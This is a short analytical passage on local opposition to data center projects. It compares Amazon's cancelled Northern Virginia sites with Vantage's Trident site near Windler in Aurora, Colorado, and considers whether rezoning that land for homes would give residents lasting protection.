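Tom's Hardware's *Amazon bows to local backlash over AI data centers* reports a similar retreat in Northern Virginia, where Amazon scrapped plans for four data centers after local opposition. Amazon is far larger than Vantage and runs its own cloud business, so it probably did not cancel them for lack of money or a tenant. That makes it more believable that opposition could sway Vantage too.

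The comparison is limited because companies that give up after protests get more news coverage than those that outlast their opponents. In Colorado Springs, planning commissioners rejected activists' attempt to stop Project Taurus, and Microsoft carried on in Aurora.

The clearest difference is in the plans for the land. The Virginia site is to become a mixed-use and residential development, so neighbors have a good idea of what will replace the data centers. Windler's residents have no such plan for the Trident site. Rezoning it for homes would protect them for longer than the moratorium, because Aurora does not allow data centers in residential zones.
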